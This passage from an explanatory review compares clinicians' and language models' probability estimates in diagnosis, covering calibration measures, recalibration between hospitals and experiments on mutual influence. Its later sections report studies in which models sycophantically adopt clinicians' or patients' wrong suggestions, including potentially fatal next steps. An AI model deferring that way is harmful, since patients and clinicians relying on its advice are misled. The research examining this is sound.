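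The scale is also ambiguous. A fact with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises a probability from 0.1% to about 1%. One candidate might call that "much more likely" because the probability has risen tenfold, and another might rate it near zero because the disease is still very improbable. Some of the models' extreme ratings may reflect how they read the scale.

In *ER-Reason*, Mehandru, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on 194 real emergency cases. They revealed the evidence in steps and asked the models to rate and rank up to five possible diagnoses at each step. Two emergency physicians working separately gave the same rating only 52.6% of the time, so many of these questions have no single answer that doctors agree on. Their final rankings were more alike, with a correlation of 0.77. The best model's rankings had a correlation of 0.63 with the physicians' agreed ranking.

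The models' accuracy fell as evidence accumulated, and Mehandru and colleagues suggest that early mistakes carried over into later steps. If those mistakes had a large effect, the models should have done worse working in steps than when they received all the evidence at once. But seven of the eight models named the right diagnosis more often at the end of the steps, including GPT-5.2 (69.6% versus 61.3%). The step-by-step format may have helped by making them consider each diagnosis in turn, and that benefit could hide some anchoring.

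### Whether the numbers fit together

Coherence is easier to check than accuracy, because it needs no reference range. The probability before a test must be a weighted average of the probabilities after each possible result:

pretest probability = share testing positive × probability after a positive result + share testing negative × probability after a negative result

Practitioners' median estimates of the probability of breast cancer were 5% before a mammogram, 50% after a positive result and 5% after a negative one. These are consistent only if nobody tests positive. GPT-4's corresponding medians for heart disease were 2.5%, 68.7% and 5%, which are inconsistent because a positive and a negative result cannot both raise the probability. However, medians can be inconsistent even when each person's estimates are consistent, and GPT-4 gave its estimates in separate runs.

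Mehandru and colleagues checked a weaker kind of coherence, whether a diagnosis rose in a model's ranking when the model rated it as more likely given new evidence, and fell when the model rated it as less likely. For six of the eight models, the ranking moved in the same direction as the rating at least 97% of the time. The lowest figure was 87%, for Claude 4.5 with extended reasoning. This check covers only the direction of a change, so a model could pass it while revising every estimate far too much.

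Vitali and Banaji's doctor-and-nurse experiment tested coherence more fully, because each model gave all its estimates in one conversation. It is not a diagnostic task, and it was easy because the models treated it as certain that nurses never perform surgery. The 294 people who had answered the same questions in an earlier study were also close to coherent, and question order affected their answers less than it affected either model's.

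Vitali and Banaji's main finding was that the models condemned people for using base rates as the models themselves did. For example, they condemned a person who said that the surgeon was probably the man because more doctors are men. People show the same inconsistency, which the researchers call Bayesian hypocrisy, but the models showed it to a greater extent. The models may have learned it from human writing or from later training to avoid sexist statements. In either case, a model's opinion of someone else's use of a base rate is a poor guide to how it uses base rates itself.

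### A poor early list and a correct final diagnosis

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) argue that models settle on a single answer too early. They tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 published cases presented in stages, from the first symptoms to treatment. According to HealthDay (2026), every model failed more than 80% of the questions about the differential diagnosis, the early list of possible diseases, but fewer than 40% of those about the final diagnosis.

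The scoring exaggerates this gap. The questions asked for all the correct options, and an answer failed if it left one out or included a wrong one. If a question lists eight diseases and a model judges each correctly 80% of the time, it will get all eight right only 0.8⁸ = 17% of the time and fail the other 83%. A final diagnosis is usually one disease, which leaves fewer chances for error. On a measure that evidently gave partial credit, the models' overall accuracy was 81 to 90%, and they scored about 21 percentage points lower on questions about the early list than on those about the final diagnosis.

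The failure rate also doesn't show whether the early lists were too short. A model would fail the question by ticking every disease or by ticking only its top diagnosis, and only the second would mean it had narrowed the diagnosis too early. Rao and colleagues tested no clinicians and left optional reasoning settings off.

Premature closure should also lead to wrong final diagnoses, because a doctor who has stopped considering other diseases will miss the right one. These models usually reached the right diagnosis, but they had help. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* explains that they received the next batch of information even after failing at the early list of possible diagnoses. In a hospital, doctors might not order the test for a disease missing from that list.

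Results from a real emergency department also suggest that language models are not generally weak at the start of a case. According to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), Brodeur and colleagues gave 76 cases to OpenAI's o1 and to physicians. With only the information available when the patient arrived, o1 gave the correct diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0 to 55.3% for the physicians. A direct test of premature closure would give models and clinicians a misleading clue, later add strong evidence for a different disease, and count how many changed their diagnosis.

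## Calibration: whether stated probabilities match what happens

Morgan and colleagues compared practitioners' estimates with ranges from published studies. With real patients, researchers can compare estimates with what happened, but they need many patients. Each patient either has pneumonia or does not, and neither result can show that a single estimate of 20% was wrong. A doctor who gives 100 patients a 20% chance of pneumonia is well calibrated at that level if 20 of them have it, and is overestimating if only 5 do.

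### Ten patients in perfect order

Suppose ten patients come to a clinic, two of them have a disease, and a doctor gives these estimates:

| Patients | Estimate for each | Number with the disease | Share with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 2 | 100% |
| 4 | 70% | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 50% | 0 | 0% |

The doctor gives both ill patients higher estimates than every healthy patient, so the doctor's discrimination is perfect, with an AUROC of 1. But the estimates average 66%, more than three times the actual share of ill patients, 20%.

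A calibration plot shows each group of patients as a point, with the estimated probability of disease on the horizontal axis and the share who had the disease on the vertical axis. If the estimates are perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. This doctor's points for 70% and 50% both lie on the bottom edge, because none of the patients in those groups had the disease.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the share of patients in each group:

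0.2 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.50

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a patient with the disease and 0 for a patient without it:

(2 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.7² + 4 × 0.5²) ÷ 10 = 0.298

Lower is better for both the Brier score and ECE. A second doctor who knew only the base rate and said 20% for all ten patients would have a Brier score of 0.16 and an ECE of zero, beating the first doctor on both measures. Researchers often report a scaled Brier score, which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for giving every patient the base rate. The first doctor's is 1 − 0.298 ÷ 0.16, or −0.86.

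ECE doesn't measure how well a model tells patients apart, so it can be misleading on its own. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 135 decisions about whether a patient needed urgent care, non-urgent care, self-care or more questions. The models' ECEs ranged from 0.133 to 0.317. Giving the same four probabilities every time, based on how often each action was right in other cases, produced an ECE of 0.009. On the Brier score, that constant answer did worse than four of the five models.

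The Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, and a low (good) score is easier to get when the event is rare. Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, asked two models whether emergency patients would move to intensive care within a day. GPT-3.5 had a better Brier score than GPT-4 (0.06 against 0.219), but it ranked patients worse, hardly better than chance. GPT-3.5 probably scored well by giving nearly everyone a low probability.

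The calibration intercept and slope describe the direction of an error. Researchers fit them to patients' outcomes with the formula

log odds of the event = intercept + slope × log odds of the estimate

Perfect calibration gives an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means the estimates are too extreme. If the slope is 1, a negative intercept means the stated odds are all too high by the same factor. With an intercept of −0.7, for example, the true odds are half the stated odds, so a third of the patients given a 50% chance have the disease.

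### Clinicians' estimates for their own patients

Clinicians also overestimate probabilities outside vignettes. In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009; first published in 1981), physicians at an outpatient clinic overestimated the probability that patients with possible pneumonia had the disease. But they responded to differences in how well symptoms predicted pneumonia, and they appeared to use base rates correctly.

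These findings are compatible if the physicians inflated all their estimates in the same way. Suppose two patients have true probabilities of 5% and 20%, and a physician multiplies both odds by six. The estimates become 24% and 60%, which are far too high, but the physician has still given full weight to the symptoms that distinguish the patients. A calibration test would show the right slope but the wrong intercept. Nixon and colleagues suggest that practitioners raise their figures for fear of missing a disease. That would produce this pattern, though other causes could too.

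A doctor who overestimates every probability can still treat patients sensibly by raising the treatment threshold to match. Christensen-Szalanski, in *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, found that most physicians acted consistently on their own estimates of pneumonia, treating patients as having the disease when the estimate exceeded some cutoff. But the cutoffs differed widely between physicians, so a physician who relied on a colleague's estimate could be misled.

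Experience can improve calibration, at least for some tests. When 56 paediatricians at different stages of training predicted the results of 392 chest X-rays, those with more training gave more accurate probabilities and were better at telling positive X-rays from negative ones. The group's predictions for 595 throat cultures did not improve consistently with training.

*Diagnosis of Pulmonary Embolism*, a review, also reports that in a few studies experienced clinicians' overall impressions sorted patients into low, moderate and high probability about as accurately as formal scores did. Sorting is harder for heart disease. *Utility of the History and Physical Examination* describes a study of 840 emergency patients with chest pain or breathlessness, 2.7% of whom had an acute coronary syndrome, meaning a heart attack or a threatened one. Clinicians' judgement had an AUROC of 0.64, but the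 researchers had excluded patients with obvious signs of a heart attack, who would have been the easiest to identify. Even accurate sorting would not show that clinicians are well calibrated, because the true rate in a "low probability" group could be 2% or 10%.

Clinicians also lower their confidence too little on harder cases. In an online experiment, 118 US general internists correctly diagnosed 55.3% of easier vignettes and 5.8% of harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10.

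### Confidence in an answer and the probability of a disease

The internists rated how sure they were of being right, which differs from estimating the probability that a patient has a given disease. A doctor who puts the chance of a lung clot at 5% and answers "no clot" should be 95% confident in that answer. Most studies of calibration in medical language models measure the model's confidence in its answers, usually on exam questions.

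Good calibration on exam questions may not carry over to patients. In *MedJev*, Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested a small open model that assigns probabilities to fixed answers without writing any text. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.028 to 0.063 on two sets of licensing questions and one of diagnostic vignettes. The model then used hospital patients' first-day records to estimate their risk of dying before discharge. Its average estimate was 31.2%, but only 2.6% of them died. It still ranked patients by risk very well (AUROC 0.926), though Lee and colleagues had trained it on notes from the same hospital database.

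A model's accuracy on exam questions depends on its knowledge and on the questions. A model that knows a great deal of medicine can still give an estimate far from a hospital's actual death rate, because that rate also depends on which patients the hospital admits.

Results on confidence can also seem to contradict each other when they measure different things. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, GPT-5 was well calibrated on medical questions. In *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, ChatGPT-5's confidence had no clear relation to whether it was right (a correlation of −0.09). These results can both be true because a model that always says 80% and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't help identify wrong answers.

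In *From ABCD to AI*, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 were all overconfident at recognising melanoma, by roughly 13 to 15 percentage points. The published figures imply an average confidence of about 80% for GPT-5 and Grok 4 and 86% for Gemini 3, while their accuracy was 65%, 67% and 71% respectively. The paper calls GPT-5 and Grok 4 better calibrated than Gemini 3 because their confidence fell by 7 to 8 points when they were wrong and Gemini 3's fell by only 2, but that drop measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

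A model can also be underconfident. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark* tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 on blistering diseases of the mouth. Claude's expected calibration error (ECE) was three times Gemini's (0.251 against 0.083), but their Brier scores for the chosen diagnosis were almost the same (0.104 and 0.109). Claude cannot have been wrong often with a Brier score that low, so most of its calibration error must have come from stating too little confidence in correct answers.

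### Three ways to get a probability from a model

*Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier version of the same team's study of 660 hospital patients. It compared the answer word and the written percentage with a third method, a conventional classifier trained on the models' internal values and the patients' diagnoses. The two models tested are now old. The table gives the ECE of each method, with a range where the models differed.

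| Method | Sepsis (43% of patients) | Irregular heartbeat (16%) | Heart failure (11%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer word | 0.07 | 0.18–0.21 | 0.21–0.25 |
| Written percentage | 0.27–0.28 | 0.25–0.43 | 0.59–0.77 |
| Classifier using the model's internal values | 0.09–0.11 | 0.05–0.06 | 0.07–0.13 |
| Classifier using the hospital data alone | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Probabilities taken from the answer word were about 33% for every patient and ranked patients no better than chance. Their expected calibration error (ECE) mostly reflects how far 33% is from each disease's base rate, even for sepsis, where the answer word looks best.

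Written percentages were also unstable. For one of the models, adding the patient's sex to the description cut the ECE for heart failure from 0.77 to 0.01. Only 11% of patients had heart failure, so the model's average estimate must have fallen from nearly 90% to about 11%, a much larger change than the patient's sex could plausibly justify.

The classifier did best of the three, but it was trained on these patients' diagnoses. Its success therefore shows that the models' internal values contain useful information, not that the models can state accurate probabilities. It also generally did no better than a classifier that used the hospital data alone.

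The probability a model gives its answer word is even less informative when the model reasons first. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) asked gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and Qwen3-14B whether each of 3,228 intensive-care patients would die in hospital. When the models answered directly, the probability of the chosen answer varied between 50% and 100%. When they reasoned first, it was nearly always close to 100%, and for gpt-oss-120b it never fell below 99.98%. Many of the written arguments ended with a verdict such as "this patient is likely to die", and the answer word only repeated it.

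Asking the same question ten times and counting the answers avoids that problem, but it did not make the models well calibrated. The ECE was 0.236 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.583 for Qwen3-14B. Qwen's Brier score was 0.519, about twice the 0.25 it would have got by predicting 50% for every patient. Telling the models to weigh the evidence for survival as well as for death lowered the ECE slightly, to 0.205 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.575 for Qwen3-14B.

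Doctors often write probabilities in words, which a model has to interpret. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models rank these words in much the same order as people do but assign them higher probabilities. A model that reads "clot unlikely" in a doctor's note may therefore assume a higher probability than the doctor meant.

### Frontier models and patients' outcomes

The best recent result comes from *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026), which studied 201 patients in a Turkish intensive-care unit who had bled from a burst artery around the brain. GPT-5.5 Thinking and two specialists estimated the chance of delayed cerebral ischaemia, a later shortage of blood to the brain, first with data from day 1, then with day 3 added, then with day 5. Of the patients, 29.9% developed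 the condition.

| Data available | Intercept (ideal 0) | Slope (ideal 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | −0.04 | 0.81 |
| Days 1 and 3 | −0.24 | 0.90 |
| Days 1, 3 and 5 | −0.35 | 0.97 |

At the last stage, GPT-5.5's estimates were slightly too high. For example, a patient given 50% had about a 41% chance. Its Brier scores were 0.183 to 0.189. Giving every patient 29.9% would have scored 0.21, so the model improved on a constant guess by only 10 to 13%. It ranked patients about as well as the specialists did. The specialists' calibration is harder to compare with the model's because they chose from four broad ranges.

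Ay and colleagues also asked the model how confident it was in each estimate. Its confidence averaged about 74% when its prediction was right and 73% when it was wrong.

GPT-5 did less well at a Japanese hospital. Matsumoto, Ishihara and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage*, gave it the records and brain scans of 175 patients with bleeding in the brain and asked how likely each was to die or leave hospital with significant disability. It ranked the patients by risk as well as a conventional model trained on the hospital's earlier patients. But its estimates were too low for a group in which 79.4% had a poor outcome. Its scaled Brier score was −0.17, where zero is the score for giving every patient the group's average risk, although the confidence interval (−0.58 to 0.10) includes zero. The older GPT-4.1 scored 0.13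 and the conventional model 0.23.

The opposite error appears in *DIASENTINEL* (2026), which describes a system built on a language model that predicts whether a person will develop type 2 diabetes within a year. The system's probabilities averaged 21.3% before its developers corrected them, while 6.0% of people developed the disease.

| Event | How often it happened | Model's estimates |
|---|---|---|
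| Death in hospital (Lee and colleagues) | 2.6% | 31.2% on average |
| Diabetes within a year (*DIASENTINEL*) | 6.0% | 21.3% on average |
| Delayed cerebral ischaemia (Ay and colleagues) | 29.9% | Close, then slightly high |
| Poor outcome after brain bleeding (Matsumoto and colleagues) | 79.4% | Too low |

The models overestimated the rare events and underestimated the common one. A model that can rank patients but has no information about how common an event is locally would tend to do this, because its estimates would stay too near the middle of the probability range. The pattern may be a coincidence, because it comes from four different models and four different events. Clinicians might show the same pattern, since nearly all the vignettes on which they overestimated described improbable diseases. A fair comparison would need clinicians' and models' percentages for the same patients,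 including some groups in which most patients have the disease.

All four events are also in the future, so predicting them differs from diagnosing a disease the patient already has. The same calibration measures apply to both.

### How later training changes calibration

A model's overconfidence often comes from the training that follows pretraining. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compared open models before and after that training on 22,267 factual questions. The expected calibration error (ECE) of Mistral-Nemo-12B rose from 0.017 to 0.264, and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.018 to 0.262. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), rewarding Qwen3-8B for correct answers to mathematics problems improved its accuracy but worsened its calibration, and its average confidence rose from 88% to over 98%.

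The reward can explain this. If developers reward only correct answers, a model loses nothing by being certain and wrong. Many tests add to the problem by giving "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which makes guessing the better strategy, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues. A penalty based on the Brier score removes the advantage. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, a model that states confidence c has an expected penalty of

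0.7 × (1 − c)² + 0.3 × c²

which is smallest when c is exactly 0.7. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that small models trained with rewards of this kind were well calibrated, while those rewarded only for correct answers were the most overconfident. Overconfidence can also be reversed afterwards. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), further training on example answers restored good calibration to models that had lost it.

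Clinicians and models can therefore both be overconfident for different reasons. If models had simply learned overconfidence from human writing, they should show it straight after pretraining. On these factual questions they hardly did, which suggests that their overconfidence resembles that of clinicians but isn't inherited from them. The evidence is weaker for percentages that a model writes out, because these experiments mostly measured the probabilities of answer words. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that models may imitate the way people express certainty. The questions also weren't about patients. Training a model on what happened to real patients can improve its calibration, as *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) reports for predictions of later clinical events.

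### Moving to another hospital

Good calibration at one hospital can disappear at another, even if the model and the disease stay the same. Suppose 30% of the patients tested at a specialist hospital have a disease, and a well-calibrated model gives one of them a 50% chance. A patient with identical findings then goes to a general clinic where 5% have it. If the findings are as common among ill patients, and among healthy ones, in both places, only the base rate has changed:

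new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate ÷ odds of the old base rate)

Suppose a model correctly gives a patient a 50% probability of disease in a clinic where 30% of patients have it. In a clinic where 5% have it, the same findings imply a probability of only about 11%, because the base-rate odds fall from 30:70 to 5:95 and the patient's odds fall in proportion, from 1 to 0.12. A model that still outputs 50% would be badly wrong, although it would rank patients as well as before. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) recommends stating the prevalence behind a probability, so that users can tell whether it applies to their own patients.

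When more than the base rate has changed, a hospital can recalibrate the model on its own patients. The usual method, Platt scaling, fits the intercept and slope described earlier and uses them to adjust each new estimate. This doesn't change the model, and it keeps the ranking of patients the same as long as the slope is positive. In the diabetes system, Platt scaling brought the probabilities much closer to the true rate.

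To recalibrate a model, a hospital needs patients whose outcomes it knows, and for rare events it may need many. Lee and colleagues report that 50 patients were enough to cut the expected calibration error (ECE) for deaths from 0.286 to about 0.03. But at a death rate of 2.6%, a sample of 50 contains 1.3 deaths on average, and about a quarter of such samples contain none. Predicting a 0% risk for every patient would have done about as well, with an ECE of 0.026. Their best result, an ECE of 0.007, is more convincing because the recalibrated model also kept its excellent ranking of patients by risk.

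A confidence correction fitted to one task may not suit another. When Lee and colleagues adjusted the model's confidence using one set of exam questions, its expected calibration error (ECE) on a separate set of diagnostic cases rose from 0.071 to 0.112. For patients, they fitted a separate correction for each outcome.

Probability estimates are harder to correct for diagnoses than for deaths. A hospital knows which patients died, but it may not know which had a lung clot, because doctors mainly scan patients they suspect of having one. A correction fitted only to scanned patients could give estimates that are too high for everyone else. Estimates for rare diseases, on which small models are badly overconfident, are the hardest to correct. For a disease that affects 1 in 10,000 patients, a sample of 200 has a 98% chance of containing no cases.

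## How clinicians and models influence each other's estimates

In most of the studies described so far, the prompt described a patient without including anyone's opinion. A clinician who consults a model will often include one, such as "I suspect a lung clot". If the model repeats the clinician's overestimate, the error came from the prompt rather than the training text, and deleting the opinion should remove it. Clinicians also revise their estimates after reading a model's answer, so errors can pass in both directions.

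### A clinician's list in the prompt

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured the effect of clinicians' opinions on models using 61 case records from the New England Journal of Medicine. They tested eight models at different reasoning settings, 21 versions in all, and ran each version 20 times per case under three conditions: the case alone, the case with an expert's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and the case with a misleading list. They made the misleading list by deleting the correct diagnosis from the expert's list and replacing the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest. They instructed the models to do their own analysis and not to mimic the clinician.

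The share of answers that included the correct diagnosis rose by 20.4 percentage points on average with the expert's list and fell by 5.4 points with the misleading one. The rise is hard to interpret because a model could have copied the correct diagnosis from the expert's list. The fall is more informative because the prompt still contained the whole case and nobody had argued for a wrong diagnosis. With the misleading list, the share fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o. For GPT-5, it fell by 10.4 points with reasoning off but only 1.7 to 4.4 points at the higher reasoning settings. It hardly changed for Gemini 3 Pro.

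Models also repeated harmful next steps from the misleading list. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal in at least one of 20 runs, and GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 25.9%. The average across all 21 versions was 32.1%, but only 5.3% of these steps appeared in more than half of the runs. A hospital could remove most of the potentially fatal steps by running the model several times and keeping only the steps that recur, although this filter also removed about a fifth of the expert's helpful steps.

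Lopez and colleagues then added a sentence in which the clinician said they were not confident. With this addition, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash included the correct diagnosis about as often with the misleading list as with no list, or slightly more often. They also kept the benefit of the expert's list. The added sentence worked much better than Wang and Redelmeier's general warning about cognitive biases, perhaps because it identified which part of the prompt deserved less weight.

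### Arguing with a model's answer

In another experiment, Lopez and colleagues had a simulated clinician disagree with the model after it had chosen a final diagnosis. The clinician argued for the correct diagnosis if the model was wrong, and for a plausible wrong one if it was right.

| Model | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5, reasoning off | 86% | 46% |
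| GPT-5, reasoning on | about 26% | about 6% |

GPT-4o accepted the argument almost every time, so its agreement gives a clinician almost no evidence about who is right. GPT-5 with reasoning was hard to mislead, but it also rejected about three quarters of the correct arguments.

Whether GPT-5 is more useful with reasoning on or off depends on how reliable the clinician is. Suppose a clinician and the model initially disagree about 100 patients, and one of them is right each time. If the clinician is right for 50 patients, GPT-5 ends up right for 70 of the 100 with reasoning off and 60 with reasoning on. If the clinician is right for only 20, GPT-5 ends up right for 61 with reasoning off and 80 with it on. To always revise its estimate by the right amount, a model would need information about the clinician's reliability and anything the clinician noticed at the bedside that the prompt leaves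 out.

The timing of a challenge also matters. Manczak, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, gave five models the 1,273 questions in the MedQA test set. When the question itself included a wrong suggestion, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 fell only from 91.2% to 89.3%. Challenges that came after the model had answered did far more damage:

| Follow-up message | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
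|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Request to check its assumptions | 69.6% | 91.8% |
| A senior clinician prefers a wrong answer | 54.0% | 92.0% |
| Reference text that supports a wrong answer | 13.5% | 47.8% |

Claude, which ran without extended thinking, lost more than 20 points after a follow-up request that favoured no answer. It may have treated any follow-up as a sign that its first answer was wrong, which is the opposite of anchoring on an earlier estimate. GPT-4.1 resisted the senior clinician's opinion but not the reference text, a short passage written to support the second most likely option without stating anything false. A hospital that connects a model to a search tool could accidentally expose it to similar passages.

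### Patients who have already decided

Patients also bring their own opinions to a consultation. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to play patients in the same 1,273 MedQA cases. Some simulated patients described their case neutrally, while others believed one of the wrong answers, emphasised whatever supported it and played down the rest. After three rounds of conversation, the tested model chose from four options.

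| Model | Neutral patient | Patient with a wrong belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% |
| o1-mini | 87.2% | 85.1% |

When a patient held a wrong belief and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered incorrectly, it chose the patient's preferred answer 81% of the time. Random errors would match that answer a third of the time. All the models tested are old, and the reasoning model, o1-mini, lost only two points.

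Some of the harm seems to have come from the conversation. Zuo and colleagues also had each of the other models interview the patient, then gave o1-mini the transcript. When patients held a wrong belief, o1-mini scored 63.7% to 75.5% on these transcripts and 85.1% when it interviewed the patient itself. The other models may have failed to draw out facts that contradicted the patient's belief, or their replies in the transcript may have misled o1-mini.

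In this experiment, patients who named a diagnosis were always wrong. Real patients are sometimes right, for instance when they recognise the pain of a second kidney stone. A model trained to ignore patients' opinions would do well on this test but worse in a clinic.

### Physicians who read a model's advice

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 US physicians to diagnose up to six vignettes with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal reference works. Graders awarded points for plausible diagnoses, for the findings for and against each one, and for sensible next steps. Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, and the adjusted difference of 2 points could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

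Some physicians may never have received good advice from GPT-4, so we can't conclude that they rejected it. The researchers had refined the prompt that GPT-4 answered on its own, while the physicians wrote their own prompts and could have steered the model with any opinions they included. GPT-4's own score may also have been higher partly because the marking rewarded complete written lists.

Physicians gained more when they had to decide what to do next. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial in which 92 physicians worked through five cases. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and spent about two minutes longer on each case.

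*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that, unlike the previous two, set out to test what happens when the advice is wrong. Its participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. All of them could consult GPT-4o's recommendations on six vignettes, but for half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three vignettes. Physicians offered the error-free advice named the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those offered the flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 18.3 percentage points. If all of that loss came from the three vignettes with erroneous recommendations, accuracy on those fell by about 37 points.

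About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician, so many of them evidently missed the errors. Because no group worked without advice, the trial can't separate how much of the gap between the groups came from the harm done by bad advice and how much from the loss of good advice.

Experience only partly protects clinicians against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

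### Advice in the form of a probability

These trials of language models scored diagnoses, reasoning or management plans, and none reported physicians' probability estimates. The mammogram ratings are closer to probability estimates because the categories radiologists use express how suspicious a finding is.

The best evidence on probabilities comes from an experiment with chest X-rays, in which the AI was an image-reading program rather than a language model. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that showing radiologists the AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them more information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves.

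The second mistake is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the base rate of pneumonia is 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. A radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray and raises the probability to 50%, or even odds, so the shadow has a likelihood ratio of 4. The AI's estimate is also 50%. If the AI used separate evidence, the odds rise fourfold again, to 4 to 1, and the probability becomes 80%. If it responded to the same shadow, the probability stays at 50%.

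A single habit can lead clinicians both to give the AI too little weight and to trust its wrong suggestions too much. A clinician who always averages their own estimate with the model's will move from 50% to 28% when the model correctly estimates 6%, which is not far enough. The same clinician will move from a correct 6% to 28% when the model wrongly estimates 50%. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) compares the radiologists with participants in another experiment and finds that both groups moved towards the AI's advice but kept some weight on their own first estimate, even though the AI was often more accurate.

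### What averaging cancels

Instead of asking a clinician to weigh a model's advice, a hospital could collect the two estimates separately and average them. Whether this helps depends on how their errors are related. Here are two cases in which the true probability of disease is 10%:

| Clinician | Model | Average | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 28% | 18 points too high |
| 80% | 70% | 75% | 65 points too high |

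In the first case, the clinician's estimate is 40 points too high and the model's is 4 points too low, so the errors partly cancel. The average is much better than the clinician's estimate but worse than the model's, and it would still lead to unnecessary treatment if the treatment threshold were 25%. To reach 10%, the hospital would have to give the model's estimate about 91% of the weight. In the second case, no weighting can help, because every weighted average lies between 70% and 80%.

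The first case resembles practitioners' and o1-preview's estimates after a positive mammogram on Morgan and colleagues' questions, and the second uses their actual median estimates for pneumonia before the X-ray. If the models inherited the pneumonia error from clinicians, averaging the two estimates adds little independent information.

More estimates do not solve this problem. If everyone makes the same shared error and each person also has an independent error of typical size s, then for the average of n estimates

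expected squared error = (shared error)² + s² ÷ n

If estimates share an error of 30 points and each also has an independent error of 20, a single estimate is typically off by 36 points, and the average of 100 estimates is still off by 30. Pooling didn't remove the shared error in the practitioners' survey either, where the median of 553 people's answers was too high on every question.

Pooling estimates helps when their errors differ. In two series of clinical cases, clinicians' averaged probabilities had better Brier scores than those of nearly every individual or team. Averaging two independent estimates improved the score by 11 to 12% and averaging four improved it by 15%, with only small gains after that. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) found that combined lists of diagnoses from as few as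 two physicians were also more accurate than individual physicians' lists.

### Pooling physicians with models

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of groups that mix physicians and models. The study combined about 40,000 lists of diagnoses from physicians with lists from five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 2,133 vignettes. It gave more weight to diagnoses near the top of a list and to those from more accurate sources. Adding one physician improved every model's results, although most of the models were more accurate than the average physician. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

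Mixed groups did well because physicians and models often missed different diagnoses. The best model left the correct diagnosis off its list in 34% of cases, and an individual physician included it in 30% of those. Physicians missed the diagnosis in 49% of cases, so if the errors had been independent, both would have missed it in about 17% of cases. The published figures imply that both missed it in about 24%, so the errors were related, probably because some vignettes were hard for both.

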